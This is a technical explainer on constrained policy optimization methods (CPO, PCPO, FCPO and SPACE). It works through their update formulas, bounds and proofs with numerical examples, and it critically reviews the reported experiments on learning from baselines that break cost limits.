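A small example shows how PCPO differs from CPO. Suppose a policy has two parameters, H and L are both the identity, and the trust region has a radius of 0.1. The reward gradient is (1, 0) and the cost gradient is (0.6, 0.8). If the policy starts 0.02 under the cost limit, the reward step (0.1, 0) adds 0.06 to the cost and puts the policy 0.04 over. The projection subtracts 0.04 × (0.6, 0.8), so the whole update is (0.076, −0.032). This puts the policy exactly at the limit and gains 0.076 of reward. CPO gains more here, 0.090, because it takes the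 best step that satisfies both the trust region and the cost limit.

Now suppose the policy starts 0.15 over the limit. No step of length 0.1 can remove the whole excess, so CPO moves by (−0.06, −0.08) and is still 0.05 over. PCPO moves by (−0.026, −0.168), which returns it to the limit in one update and loses less reward. But this step has length 0.17, so it ends well outside the trust region, where the linear prediction of cost is less reliable. PCPO can always take a step because its projection, unlike CPO's recovery step, may leave the trust region.

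### What do the bounds guarantee?

Yang and colleagues prove that if the current policy satisfies the limit, one update with the KL projection gives

J_C(π_new) ≤ h + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where h is the cost limit. To find ε_C, average the old policy's cost advantages over the new policy's actions in each state, and take the largest absolute value over all states. The bound on reward has the same form: an update can lower J_R by at most √(2δ) γ ε_R / (1 − γ)², with ε_R defined in the same way.

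The size of the bound depends mainly on the discount factor. In the experiments, δ was 0.0001 and γ was 0.995 for the robots and 0.999 for two traffic tasks. The table adds γ = 0.99 and assumes ε_C = 0.1, which means that in the worst state the new policy's choices add 0.1 to the expected future cost. The last column gives the highest possible discounted total cost if each step costs at most 1.

| Discount factor γ | Factor multiplying ε_C | Excess allowed if ε_C = 0.1 | Highest possible total cost |
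|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 140 | 14 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 563 | 56 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 14,128 | 1,413 | 1,000 |

If a car is allowed to brake five times, the bound at γ = 0.99 guarantees at most 19 brakings. At γ = 0.999, the bound exceeds the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. A smaller ε_C would tighten the bound, and small updates usually make ε_C small. But ε_C is a maximum over all states, and the trust region limits only the average change in the policy, so the policy can still change a lot in a state it seldom visits.

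If a policy is over the limit by b, the proof replaces δ in both bounds with δ + b²/(2aᵀH⁻¹a). If m is the most that one trust-region step can reduce the cost, the replacement multiplies the allowed excess by √(1 + (b/m)²), so a policy that is over the limit by 3m gets a bound about 3.2 times as loose.

When the starting policy is allowed, CPO and PCPO have the same bound, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that satisfies the limit every time, provided that the first policy does. It adds the worst-case prediction error to the predicted cost. This makes the steps tiny when γ is close to 1, so CPO instead uses a trust region, which limits the size of any violation but does not rule it out. Both bounds also assume that each update is solved exactly, but the working algorithms use linear approximations and sampled data.

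### PCPO's results

The evidence for PCPO is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues tested it on four tasks: collecting green apples while limiting the number of red fruit, running in a circle inside a safe zone, controlling traffic lights, and steering autonomous vehicles through a bottleneck. On average, over five runs of each task, it had about 3.5 times fewer violations and 15% more reward than the algorithms it was compared with. It was also the only algorithm that learned to satisfy the limit in every task, although it did slightly worse on the traffic tasks, where the limit was zero. For the same reward, it had 66 times fewer violations than CPO when a point robot ran in a circle, and 15 times fewer when the robot gathered apples.

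Two choices in the set-up probably favoured PCPO. All the algorithms used the same small trust region, which slows CPO's recovery from a violation but doesn't restrict PCPO's projection. CPO also ran without the safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had given it.

### A cost budget for each state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take another route and break the overall limit into a condition for each state. They assign every state x a budget L(x) for the cost still to come, and require that

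(cost in x) + (expected budget of the next state) ≤ L(x).

If this condition holds in every state and the starting state's budget is within the limit, then the policy's expected total cost is also within the limit. The condition is linear in the action probabilities, which makes it easy to enforce. Budget functions of this kind are called Lyapunov functions, and control theorists use them to prove that a system is stable.

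The budgets come from a policy that already satisfies the limit. If that policy brakes three times a lap on average and the limit is five, the algorithm can distribute the two spare brakings over the states. The method therefore cannot start from a policy that breaks the limit. It also finds the best allowed policy only if the starting policy is close enough to that policy, because otherwise the budgets may exclude the best one.

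### Starting over the limit

A neural network with random initial parameters often does break the limit, and so may a policy after a bad update. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed their algorithm, FCPO, so that every policy is a valid starting point. They replace the hard constraint with a penalty on the excess alone:

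J_R(π) − σ max(0, J_C(π) − h_C).

Without a baseline, no fixed weight on the whole cost could keep the car at p = 0.3, but a penalty on only the cost above the limit does. Driving fast more often raises the objective until p reaches 0.3, then lowers it if the penalty weight σ is greater than 1. In general, σ must be at least as large as the constraint's Lagrange multiplier at the best allowed policy. That multiplier is unknown in advance, but setting σ too high doesn't change the optimum.

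Sun and colleagues prove that with a large enough σ, the violation never grows from one update to the next, wherever training starts. As with CPO, the proof applies to a version that takes very small steps. The practical version adds a trust region, and its bound has the same √(2δ)/(1 − γ)² form as before. It also splits each update into simpler subproblems, and the resulting weight on cost behaves like a PID-controlled multiplier.

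FCPO was compared with four other methods on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. FOCOPS is the first-order method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross, and P3O penalizes cost above the limit without using a trust region. Each cell in the table gives the average reward, followed by the average cost.

| Task | CPO | FOCOPS | PID multiplier | P3O | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 87 / 15 | 64 / 84 | 87 / 47 | 56 / 1 | 96 / 14 |
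| PointGoal | 20 / 26 | 17 / 29 | 9 / 29 | 1 / 28 | 21 / 30 |
| Swimmer | 39 / 27 | 45 / 25.2 | 41 / 23 | 21 / 43 | 147 / 19 |
| Humanoid | 6,388 / 0.2 | 5,934 / 20 | 6,408 / 37 | 5,986 / 286 | 6,620 / 6 |
| Tasks within the limit, of 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

FCPO had the highest reward on all eight tasks. On the two it failed, PointGoal and CarGoal, it also had the highest cost of the five methods, so some of its reward there came from breaking the limit. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Sun and colleagues trained the models with a single random seed and tested them with ten, so the numbers don't measure how much the outcome varies between training runs. The results for CPO and P3O on another task, CarCircle, are identical, including the standard deviations, probably because of a copying error. Results varied widely between trials. For example, CPO's cost on PointCircle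 averaged 15, with a standard deviation of 59.

### Which method works best?

These methods have no settled ranking. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO was clearly better than primal-dual training at holding the limit. Belouadah and colleagues cite a later benchmark, from 2019, in which simpler methods matched or outperformed second-order ones such as CPO. Sun and colleagues found that CPO took 22–32% longer to run. They describe it as stable but conservative, which fits its low reward in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation test.

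Most comparisons come from papers that introduce a new method, and the new method usually wins. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) tests penalty, multiplier and trust-region methods on eight tasks and reports consistently good results for its own. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) does the same on four tasks against CPO, FOCOPS, P3O and others, though it also reports the share of individual episodes that break the limit.

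Limits close to zero are particularly hard to learn under. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, observe that a learner with such a limit on its total cost often either stops improving or stays above the limit. In an episode of thousands of steps, a single bad action is enough to exceed the limit, and the total doesn't show which action was responsible. Zhang and colleagues recommend a limit on the expected future cost in every state the agent visits.

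In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested existing methods, rather than a new algorithm of their own, on nine industrial planning problems, such as deciding when to switch power stations on and off or how to blend fuels to specification. The methods handled some of these problems, but others exposed what the paper calls "fundamental limitations in current approaches".

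## How does the SPACE algorithm learn from a baseline that may break the constraint?

SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration) adds a step to PCPO. Between PCPO's reward step and its projection onto the cost limit, SPACE projects the policy to within a certain distance of the baseline, and it widens that distance when learning goes badly. The project page, *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies*, illustrates the aim with two driving instructors, a former racing driver who drives dangerously and a former school bus driver who drives inefficiently. The agent should be able to learn from either without picking up their faults.

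### The three steps

For each update, the agent runs its current policy π_k and uses the trajectories to estimate advantages for reward, cost and distance. It then computes three policies in turn.

1. **Reward.** Find the policy π′ with the highest average A_R, subject to an average KL(π′ ‖ π_k) of at most δ.
2. **Baseline.** Replace π′ with the nearest policy π″ that satisfies J_D(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × (average A_D) ≤ h_D.
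3. **Cost.** Replace π″ with the nearest policy π_k+1 that satisfies J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) × (average A_C) ≤ h_C.

The averages run over the states that π_k visits and the actions of the candidate policy. The cost projection takes priority because it comes last. If no policy satisfies both limits, the agent should end up within the cost limit but farther from the baseline than allowed.

Distance needs more care than cost, because braking has the same cost under any policy, while the divergence in a state changes as soon as the agent's own probabilities do. Yang and colleagues write the divergence as D(s), a function of the state alone. An advantage built from the old policy's D(s) reflects whether an action leads to states where the agent and the baseline disagree, but not whether the baseline would have taken that action. For the car that chooses once per lap between fast and slow, this advantage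 is zero for both actions, so step 2 has no direction to move in. Giving each action the penalty ln[π_k(a|s) / π_B(a|s)] solves the problem, because the average penalty is the KL divergence and the resulting gradient is correct.

### The update in one formula

Solving the three problems exactly is impractical for a neural network. As in PCPO, Yang and colleagues use linear approximations of reward, distance and cost around the current parameters θ, and a quadratic one of the KL divergence. The gradient of the reward is g, and H is again the matrix that converts a change in parameters into a KL divergence. The distance has gradient a and current excess b = J_D(π_k) − h_D. The cost has gradient c and current excess d = J_C(π_k) − h_C. (In the PCPO formula, a and b referred to the cost.) The update is

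θ_new = θ + s H⁻¹g − w_D L⁻¹a − w_C L⁻¹c,

where

s = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g)

w_D = max(0, (s aᵀH⁻¹g + b) / (aᵀL⁻¹a))

w_C = max(0, (s cᵀH⁻¹g + d) / (cᵀL⁻¹c)).

The first term after θ is the reward step. The other two are corrections like PCPO's, each removing a predicted excess. As before, L is H for the KL projection and I for the 2-norm projection, which uses ordinary distance between parameters.

The predictions are right only if a and c are the gradients of the totals J_D and J_C. The paper's definitions leave out the factor 1/(1 − γ) that appears in steps 2 and 3. That factor is 100 at γ = 0.99, so anyone implementing the paper's formula needs to restore it.

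### A worked example

Suppose a policy has two parameters, both currently zero, and H and L are identity matrices. Let g = (1, 0) and δ = 0.5, so the trust region has a radius of 1. For the cost, c = (1, 0) and d = −0.5, so the policy is 0.5 under the limit. For the distance, a = (−1, 1) and b = 1.6, so the policy is well outside the region around the baseline.

The reward step goes to (1, 0), where the predicted distance exceeds its limit by −1 + 1.6 = 0.6. Dividing by aᵀa = 2 gives w_D = 0.3, and subtracting 0.3 × (−1, 1) gives (1.3, −0.3). The cost there is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 over the limit, so the last projection subtracts 0.8 × (1, 0) and ends at (0.5, −0.3), exactly on the cost limit.

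The formula gives a different answer. It calculates both corrections from (1, 0), where the cost is only 0.5 over the limit, and adds them up:

(1, 0) + (0.3, −0.3) − (0.5, 0) = (0.8, −0.3).

| Point | Parameters | Cost above the limit | Distance above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | (0, 0) | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| After the reward step | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After the baseline projection | (1.3, −0.3) | 0.8 | 0 |
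| After the cost projection, in sequence | (0.5, −0.3) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Result of the formula | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

So the formula breaks the linearised cost constraint that step 3 is supposed to enforce. The missing 0.3 is the cost that the move towards the baseline added, which the cost correction ignores. Whenever the cost correction is active, the formula ends up with a predicted excess of

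−w_D cᵀL⁻¹a.

The error is positive when moving towards the baseline raises the cost, as it typically does if the baseline drives too fast. With a cautious baseline, the error is negative, and the policy ends further below the limit than necessary. The formula is therefore least safe with the kind of baseline that SPACE was designed to handle.

Yang and colleagues state in their derivation that the third step projects the policy from step 1, rather than the one from step 2, to reduce computation. But projecting the policy from step 2 would take little extra computation. It only requires subtracting w_D cᵀL⁻¹a from the numerator of w_C, and the algorithm has already computed L⁻¹a.

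Even the correct sequence leaves the distance constraint unsatisfied, because the second projection partly undoes the first. Yang and colleagues had suggested alternating projections in the PCPO paper for problems with several constraints. In the example, further rounds would halve the amount by which the distance exceeds its limit each time, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, and approach (0.5, −1.1), where both constraints hold. That point is outside the trust region, at 1.21 from the start, and no step within the trust region satisfies both constraints.

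*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) instead projects onto all the constraints jointly and proves that the result stays inside the trust region. The proof requires the current policy to satisfy every constraint, so that leaving the policy unchanged is always allowed. A SPACE agent that begins far from its baseline doesn't meet that condition. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) avoids projection by building trust regions that contain only safe policies. It argues that PCPO's projection makes learning more stable but limits the reward.

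### When the distance limit grows

If h_D stayed fixed, SPACE would amount to PCPO with a second constraint. The main new idea is to let h_D grow. Yang and colleagues start it at a small value and increase it if the latest policy has a higher cost than the one before or a lower reward. A rising cost may mean that no policy near the baseline satisfies the cost limit. A falling reward may mean that the agent needs more room to explore. The rule they use in practice is

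new h_D = h_D + 10 (J_C(π_k) − h_C)².

This matters for the two-action car, whose baseline drives fast on 80% of laps. The cost limit allows 30%, and h_D starts at 0.1, which only policies that drive fast on at least about 60% of laps can satisfy. If the agent is exactly at 30% and we ignore the tiny reward step, projecting in sequence keeps it there, because the last step cancels the pull toward the baseline. The formula moves it to 55%. If h_D never changed, later updates would settle at about 43%, permanently violating the cost limit.

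With the growth rule, the violation is brief. The jump to 55% raises the cost, so h_D increases by 10 × 0.245², or 0.60, to 0.70. The increase takes effect one update later, so the next policy is still pulled partly toward the baseline and drives fast on 36% of laps. The policy after that is back at 30%. Its divergence of 0.58 is now within the distance limit, so the baseline no longer pulls the agent over the cost limit.

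The rule also lets an agent move away from a cautious baseline. If the baseline drives fast on 5% of laps, the agent needs an h_D of 0.32 to reach 30%. If the agent's share of fast laps rises from 5% to 6%, its cost increases, so h_D grows by 10 × 0.24², or 0.58. The rule raises h_D after any increase in cost, even a safe one far below the limit.

The size of each increase depends on how far the cost is from the limit in either direction. In the car race, where the limit is 5 brakings and h_D starts at 5, the rule gives these values:

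| Expected brakings | Increase in h_D | h_D after one increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 165 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5.2 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 90 | 95 |

The values of h_D are totals for a whole episode of up to 1,000 steps. Over 1,000 steps, a total of 5 is an average divergence of 0.005 per step, enough to lower a braking probability from 0.50 to 0.45, while a total of 95 is enough to lower it to about 0.29. One increase in h_D can therefore let the policy move considerably further from the baseline.

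The rule is weakest in the middle of the table, where an agent right at the cost limit gets no increase, however poor its reward. This could easily happen with a baseline that is near the limit and does the task badly. The agent copies the baseline, reaches the cost limit, and then has to stay close to the baseline. In practice, noise in the cost estimates will cause some increases, but they will be small.

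The constant 10 also depends on the units of cost. If a designer counts each braking as 2, the same violation increases h_D four times as much. Yang and colleagues report that the choice of constant has little effect on performance, because later updates can increase h_D again. Later updates can't decrease it, so once the limit has grown, the baseline influences the agent again only if the agent's divergence exceeds the new limit. Unlike a fading penalty, SPACE relaxes the limit according to how learning is going, but both methods are based on the assumption that the agent will need the baseline less and less.

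Noise can also trigger increases. If the policy has stopped changing and the estimation errors are independent, the measured cost rises on half of updates and the measured reward falls on half, so at least one of the two conditions holds on three quarters of updates.

### What Lemma 4.1 establishes

Yang and colleagues derive the squared term in their rule from a result they call Lemma 4.1. It states that if the new distance limit is at least

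h_D + O((J_C(π_k) − h_C)²),

then the region around the baseline contains a policy that satisfies the cost limit, and it also reaches the boundary of the allowed set, where policies use up the cost limit exactly. The first property makes the problem solvable, and the second gives the agent room to explore. The notation O(·) stands for a quantity of the given order with an unspecified constant. Since it normally marks an upper bound, a requirement to be "at least O(...)" doesn't strictly exclude anything.

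The proof has a more serious problem. The argument is meant to give a lower bound on the distance between the baseline and a policy on the cost boundary. Such a bound shows how much h_D must grow at least. The lemma claims that this much growth is enough, which a lower bound can't establish.

The lower bound itself starts from an inequality that Achiam and colleagues proved for CPO. For any two policies π and π′,

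J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × (average A_C) − 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² × (average √(KL/2)),

where the averages are over the states of π, and A_C is averaged over the actions of π′. Yang and colleagues drop the advantage term and rearrange the rest into

average KL(π′ ‖ π) ≥ (1 − γ)⁴ (J_C(π) − J_C(π′))² / (2γ²ε_C²).

Dropping the advantage term matters because the actions come from π′. If they came from π, the term would be zero, because a policy's average advantage over itself is zero. Achiam and colleagues point out that with actions from π′, the term equals the cost difference for small policy changes, so it cancels nearly everything the rearranged inequality depends on.

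The two-action car gives a counterexample when it chooses again on each lap and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose π drives fast on 30% of laps and π′ on 31%. The discounted costs differ by 0.1, and ε_C is 0.01. The inequality requires a divergence of at least 0.0062, but the actual divergence is 0.00024, about 26 times smaller. Replacing ε_C with the largest advantage of any single action and adjusting the constant gives a valid bound with the same squared cost difference, but it is still only a lower bound on the divergence.

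The next step in the proof relates three policies: the agent's current one, the baseline, and the one on the cost boundary. It uses an exact identity:

KL(boundary ‖ baseline) − KL(current ‖ baseline) = KL(boundary ‖ current) + a cross term.

The left side is how much h_D must grow if the agent is exactly at the current distance limit. The squared cost difference bounds the first term on the right. Yang and colleagues absorb the cross term into the O(·), although it can be large and have either sign.

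Suppose the unsafe baseline is at 80% and the agent is at 60%. To include the boundary policy at 30%, h_D has to grow by 0.48. The divergence between the boundary policy and the agent's policy contributes 0.18 of this, and the cross term contributes 0.29. If the agent is at 10% instead, the cross term is −0.72, and the boundary policy is already closer to the baseline than the agent is.

Near the boundary, the cross term shrinks in proportion to the cost difference, while the increase from the practical rule shrinks with its square. An agent at 31% needs h_D to grow by 0.022, but the rule adds only 10 × 0.01² = 0.001. No fixed constant can make the increase large enough for every small violation. Repeated increases may still raise h_D enough if the agent stays over the limit and keeps meeting one of the two conditions for growth.

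The constant 10 doesn't come from the proof either. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the proof's constant is about 0.0000005, which is 20 million times smaller. The settings listed for the experiments use undiscounted cost (γ = 1), so the factor (1 − γ)⁴ makes the bound zero. Yang and colleagues say they designed the conditions for increasing h_D empirically. The growth rule is best regarded as a sensible heuristic, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

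### The convergence theorem

Theorem 5.1 concerns how fast SPACE settles down. It treats learning as minimising a function f(θ), the negative of the reward, over the overlap of two sets: the parameters that satisfy the cost limit and those close enough to the baseline. It assumes that

- both sets are convex, closed and of limited diameter, and they overlap
- the gradient of f has a limited size and doesn't change too abruptly.

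A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies entirely inside it. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that suitable step sizes exist for which SPACE reaches an ε-first-order stationary point within O(ε⁻²) iterations. At such a point θ*,

∇f(θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*) ≥ −ε for every allowed θ,

so to a linear approximation, no move to another allowed point improves the reward by more than ε. Making ε ten times smaller takes up to a hundred times as many iterations. The theorem concerns only this kind of local result. The agent may stop at a policy that is much worse than the best allowed one.

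Neural network policies generally don't satisfy the convexity assumption. Suppose one network safely steers left around an obstacle and another safely steers right. Averaging their parameters may produce a network that steers into the obstacle. The assumption that the sets overlap is just as important, and it doesn't hold when the baseline is unsafe and h_D is small. Lemma 4.1 was supposed to solve this problem. The theorem also assumes that both sets are fixed, but SPACE changes one of them whenever h_D grows.

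The algorithm in the proof differs from the one that Yang and colleagues run in their experiments. The proof's version applies the two projections in sequence, while the experimental version adds two corrections from the same point. If the current policy satisfies the cost limit, the proof's version also reverses the order of the projections and ends with the baseline projection, which can leave the updated policy over the cost limit. Each step size in the proof depends on the policies that the step produces, while the experiments use a fixed δ of 0.0001, or 0.0005 for the car race.

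The argument for the O(ε⁻²) rate also contains an error. It depends on the theorem's claim that every update before convergence increases the reward by at least a certain amount. A counterexample has a single parameter x with a reward equal to x, a baseline region from 0 to 1, a cost region from 0 to 0.5, and a starting point of x = 0.9. All the assumptions hold, but the cost projection has to bring x down to 0.5 or below, so the reward falls by at least 0.4 whatever the step size. In general, an agent that has been earning reward by breaking a limit can expect to lose some of that reward when it returns within the limit. The example refutes the guaranteed improvement, but it doesn't show that SPACE fails to converge, since SPACE still finds the best allowed point here in a single update.

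For comparison, Belouadah and colleagues analyse CSPO, their algorithm without a baseline, and do not assume convexity. They assume that the functions are smooth with bounded gradients and that some policy satisfies the limit with a margin. Their rate is of order ε⁻⁶, so making ε ten times smaller can take a million times as many iterations. This bound is a poor guide to running times, but it gives an idea of how much the convexity assumption contributes to the faster rate.

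### KL divergence or 2-norm?

The choice of L affects where SPACE comes to rest. With the KL projection, it stops where

η_R g = η_D a + η_C c,

with η_R, η_D and η_C as the step sizes for reward, distance and cost. This is the usual condition for a constrained optimum: whatever would increase the reward also pushes against one of the limits. With the 2-norm projection, the condition is η_R g = H(η_D a + η_C c), and the additional H means that the agent can stop too early.

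For example, ignore the baseline and suppose that H is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, that g = (1, 1) and c = (1, 0.25), and that the policy is exactly at the cost limit. The reward step points along H⁻¹g = (1, 0.25). The 2-norm correction points in the opposite direction and cancels it, so the policy stops changing. Yet moving along (−0.25, 1), as the KL projection does, would increase the reward without changing the cost. Theorem 5.1 covers the 2-norm version only by defining a stationary point differently, so "convergence" means something weaker there.

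The 2-norm version is also more sensitive to the network's parameters. Some parameters may hardly affect the action probabilities, and H⁻¹g can then change them by very large amounts. The KL projection treats these changes as small because they barely alter the policy, whereas the 2-norm measures their full size. This difference appears in Theorem 5.1, where the guaranteed improvement for the 2-norm shrinks when H has very small singular values, which correspond to parameter directions in which the policy hardly changes.

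The theoretically weaker projection sometimes works better. Yang and colleagues tried both, then used the KL projection for the robot tasks and the car race, and the 2-norm projection for the two traffic tasks. In the task where a point robot gathers apples, the KL projection earned 25% more reward than the 2-norm at the same level of constraint satisfaction. In the traffic-light task, the 2-norm earned less reward but kept the cost closer to the limit, and in the bottleneck task it did better on both measures. Yang and colleagues give no rule for choosing in advance, so a user would have to train with each.

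### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Yang and colleagues don't guarantee that h_D will grow enough for the region around the baseline to include the best allowed policy, even if it includes some allowed policy. They suggest running SPACE several times, using the policy learned in each run as the baseline for the next. In the bottleneck task, SPACE improved on a baseline taken from an earlier PCPO run, which is encouraging but covers only a single round on one task.

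They also admit that the agent still breaks the cost limit while it learns. Their explanation is that any learning system has to try various actions before it finds a policy that satisfies the constraint. Staying close to the baseline offers no protection unless the baseline itself is known to be safe. *SPoRt* (2025), which also projects a policy to near an existing one, makes this dependence explicit. Its limit on the probability of a violation within T steps is

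ε_base × α^T,

where ε_base is the existing policy's own violation probability and α sets how far the new policy may depart from it. If ε_base is 0.1%, α is 1.01 and an episode lasts 100 steps, the limit is 0.27%. With a baseline that breaks the rules in half of all episodes, the same calculation gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing.

A small initial h_D can also make results less consistent between runs. Yang and colleagues started it between 3 and 10, depending on the task, and tried 1, 5 and 25 on two of the tasks. Average performance was similar across these values, but in the car race the reward varied six times as much between runs with a starting value of 1 as with 25. They suspect that when the agent is far from the baseline, the projection is so long that the linear approximation becomes inaccurate and the policy zigzags.

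The SPACE paper calls its assumption about the diameters of the two sets in Theorem 5.1 "too strong". SPACE also handles only one baseline at a time. For several baselines, the paper proposes, but doesn't test, measuring the distance to each and projecting towards the nearest, so that the baseline interferes as little as possible with the reward step. This method would not favour safer baselines, so a policy already close to a less safe one would keep learning from it.

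A policy that never broke the limit in training can still fail badly if its surroundings change unexpectedly. Yang and colleagues say this is a particular concern for self-driving cars and personalised chatbots.

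## What do experiments show about learning from flawed baselines?

Yang and colleagues report that SPACE had 10 times fewer constraint violations and 40% more reward than rival algorithms, averaged over their tasks. Their proofs don't establish that the growing distance limit works, so the evidence for it comes from these experiments. The results support the idea that an agent can learn something useful from a baseline that violates the constraints, but a simpler method matched SPACE on the robot tasks, so they don't show that SPACE is generally the best way to do it.

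### The tasks and the rivals

The experiments cover five tasks, two of which come in a version for a point-shaped robot and a version for the four-legged ant.

| Task | Reward for | Cost for | Cost limit | Policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather (point / ant) | Green apples | Each red apple | 0.5 / 0.2 | 1,200 / 1,500 |
| Circle (point / ant) | Running fast in a wide circle | Each step outside a safe zone | 5 / 5 | 1,000 / 2,500 |
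| Grid | High traffic speeds | Lights that stay red for over 7 seconds | 0 | 200 |
| Bottleneck | Vehicles that get through | Human drivers stuck below 5 m/s for over 10 seconds | 0 | 300 |
| Car race | Tiles crossed | Each braking | 5 | 600 |

Yang and colleagues classify the two traffic limits as fairness constraints. They averaged each result over five training runs with different random seeds. A single run of the car race took nearly a week on their hardware, which may explain why they did only five.

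The comparison methods were PCPO, which uses no baseline, and four hybrids that add either a fixed or a fading penalty on distance from the baseline to CPO or PCPO. The formulas printed for the hybrids probably don't match the code. They add the divergence to the objective instead of subtracting it, which would drive the agent away from the baseline, but in the car race the agents with a fixed penalty moved steadily closer to it. The printed rule for the fading penalties would keep their weight at 1, but they probably did fade, because they gave different results from the fixed ones.

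The hybrids also had a penalty weight of 1 in every task. At that weight, one unit of divergence cancels a tenth of the reward for a green apple in the gather tasks, but all of the highest possible reward for a step in the grid task, so the same weight is unlikely to suit both. For SPACE, in contrast, Yang and colleagues tried both the KL and the 2-norm projection and reported the better one for each task.

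### Twenty minutes of human driving

To get a baseline for the car race, Yang and colleagues recorded a person playing the game for 20 minutes with the arrow keys. The player was told to stay in the lane but not told of any limit on braking. They then trained a policy on the recorded images, actions and rewards using DDPG, an algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring and favours the best one. The resulting policy earned a reward of about 5. This is a discounted total, with 95% of the weight on the first 300 steps, so it isn't a count of tiles.

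The low reward may be due to the training rather than the person's driving. DDPG normally corrects its estimates by trying actions out, but here it had only the recording. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that TD3, a refinement of DDPG, isn't designed for learning from fixed data and may overestimate the value of actions. Yang and colleagues don't report the player's score, so it is impossible to tell how much the driving and the training each contributed to the flaw.

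The baseline was still of some use. SPACE's divergence from this human-derived policy fell early in training and rose later. The agents with a fixed penalty kept moving closer to the baseline, which drove poorly, and their reward suffered. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar effect without cost constraints. A method that pulls the learner towards mediocre recorded behaviour improved faster once the learner discarded the recordings.

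SPACE reached a reward of 40 with a third as many violations as PCPO, the best rival, but "violations" here means the total cost since the start of training, including the five brakings allowed in each episode. The result therefore partly reflects how fast SPACE learns. If two cars brake four times in every episode and one needs three times as many episodes to reach a reward of 40, that car is counted as having three times as many violations, although neither exceeds the limit.

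### Behind the averages

Yang and colleagues don't say how they combined tasks and competing methods to get their averages. An average of ten times fewer violations could mean three times fewer in four tasks and 38 times fewer in a fifth, so the results for single tasks are more informative.

In the grid, bottleneck and car-race tasks, SPACE was the only algorithm that ended up within the cost limit every time, and it met the limit at least twice as fast as the others. It also earned at least 10% more reward than the best of the other algorithms in the bottleneck and car-race tasks. Its final reward was lower in the grid task, where the other algorithms earned more by exceeding the limit and never found a policy that met it. This result still favours SPACE, because a policy that exceeds the limit doesn't solve the task.

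The grid task is also the clearest case of a baseline that helps with safety despite breaking the cost limit. The limit was zero, so even the near-limit baseline exceeded it, but SPACE met the limit sooner with this baseline than PCPO did without one.

The comparison with PCPO is less fair in the bottleneck task. There the baseline was the final policy from an earlier PCPO run, so SPACE benefited from two training runs and PCPO from only one. The other traffic and robot baselines also came from a safe-learning algorithm, whose training took time and probably caused violations of its own. Experiments commonly leave this earlier training out of their results. In the *SPoRt* experiments, too, the existing policy broke the rules several times during its training, and the results don't count those violations. Leaving them out is reasonable if the policy already exists for another purpose or was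 trained in a simulator. Otherwise, a fair comparison has to include the time and violations involved in training the baseline.

Even with a baseline, SPACE didn't prevent violations during training. In both point-robot tasks, the very first policy was already over the limit.

### Where simpler methods did as well

The main text of the SPACE paper plots the full comparison only for the two traffic tasks and the car race, as the more challenging cases. The appendix compares SPACE with fading-penalty methods on the robot tasks. Yang and colleagues report there that CPO and PCPO with a fading penalty had comparable or slightly better reward and cost than SPACE, although they write in the caption to the same curves that SPACE outperformed both. In the car race, CPO with a fading penalty failed to improve its reward, while the PCPO version did better. An engineer with a task like the robot ones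 could reasonably try a fading penalty first, since it is easier to implement.

How much the growing distance limit helps also depends on the task. In the ant circle task, where the agent had to move far from its baseline to do well, SPACE earned 2.3 times more reward with a growing limit than with a fixed one. In the point gather task, the growing limit made no difference to the reward, and the agent's divergence from the baseline fell throughout training.

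In the car race, the spread differed sixfold between small and large starting limits. Each setting had only five runs, but chance alone would rarely produce more than about a threefold difference.

Yang and colleagues also compared two opposite kinds of flawed baseline on the robot tasks. SPACE ended up within the cost limit with both. Progress was faster early on with the over-limit baseline, which had the higher reward, and faster later with the low-cost baseline. In the point circle task, where the agent started over the limit, the low-cost baseline brought it back under quickly. In the ant gather task, where the agent started under the limit, the over-limit baseline made reward rise faster at around update 200. By the end of training on the two ant tasks, the choice of baseline had no effect on the reward, because the growing limit on distance from the baseline had let the agent move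 away from it.

### Why pre-training stalled

Another method compared with SPACE first reduced the agent's divergence from the baseline until the agent earned about the same reward, then maximised reward without using the baseline. In the point circle, ant gather and ant circle tasks, the agent hardly improved after the switch, though it stayed within the cost limit. In the point gather task, it got stuck at the baseline's level of reward, which SPACE exceeded. In the car race, it eventually matched SPACE's reward, but more slowly and with more violations.

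Yang and colleagues attribute the stall to low entropy, meaning the copied policy had too little randomness left to explore. This is plausible, but they don't report restoring the randomness to see whether learning resumed. The extra violations in the car race may have a simpler cause, since the second phase, as the paper describes it, maximised reward with no cost constraint.

Learners that do have a constraint can also stall after pre-training, because the Lagrange multiplier they inherit from training on recorded data can be far too high, which keeps them from exploring. In one simulated task in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024), the inherited multiplier was about 1,500, while learning by trial and error needed only about 0.65. A multiplier that is too low allows extensive constraint violations.

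### SPACE in later comparisons

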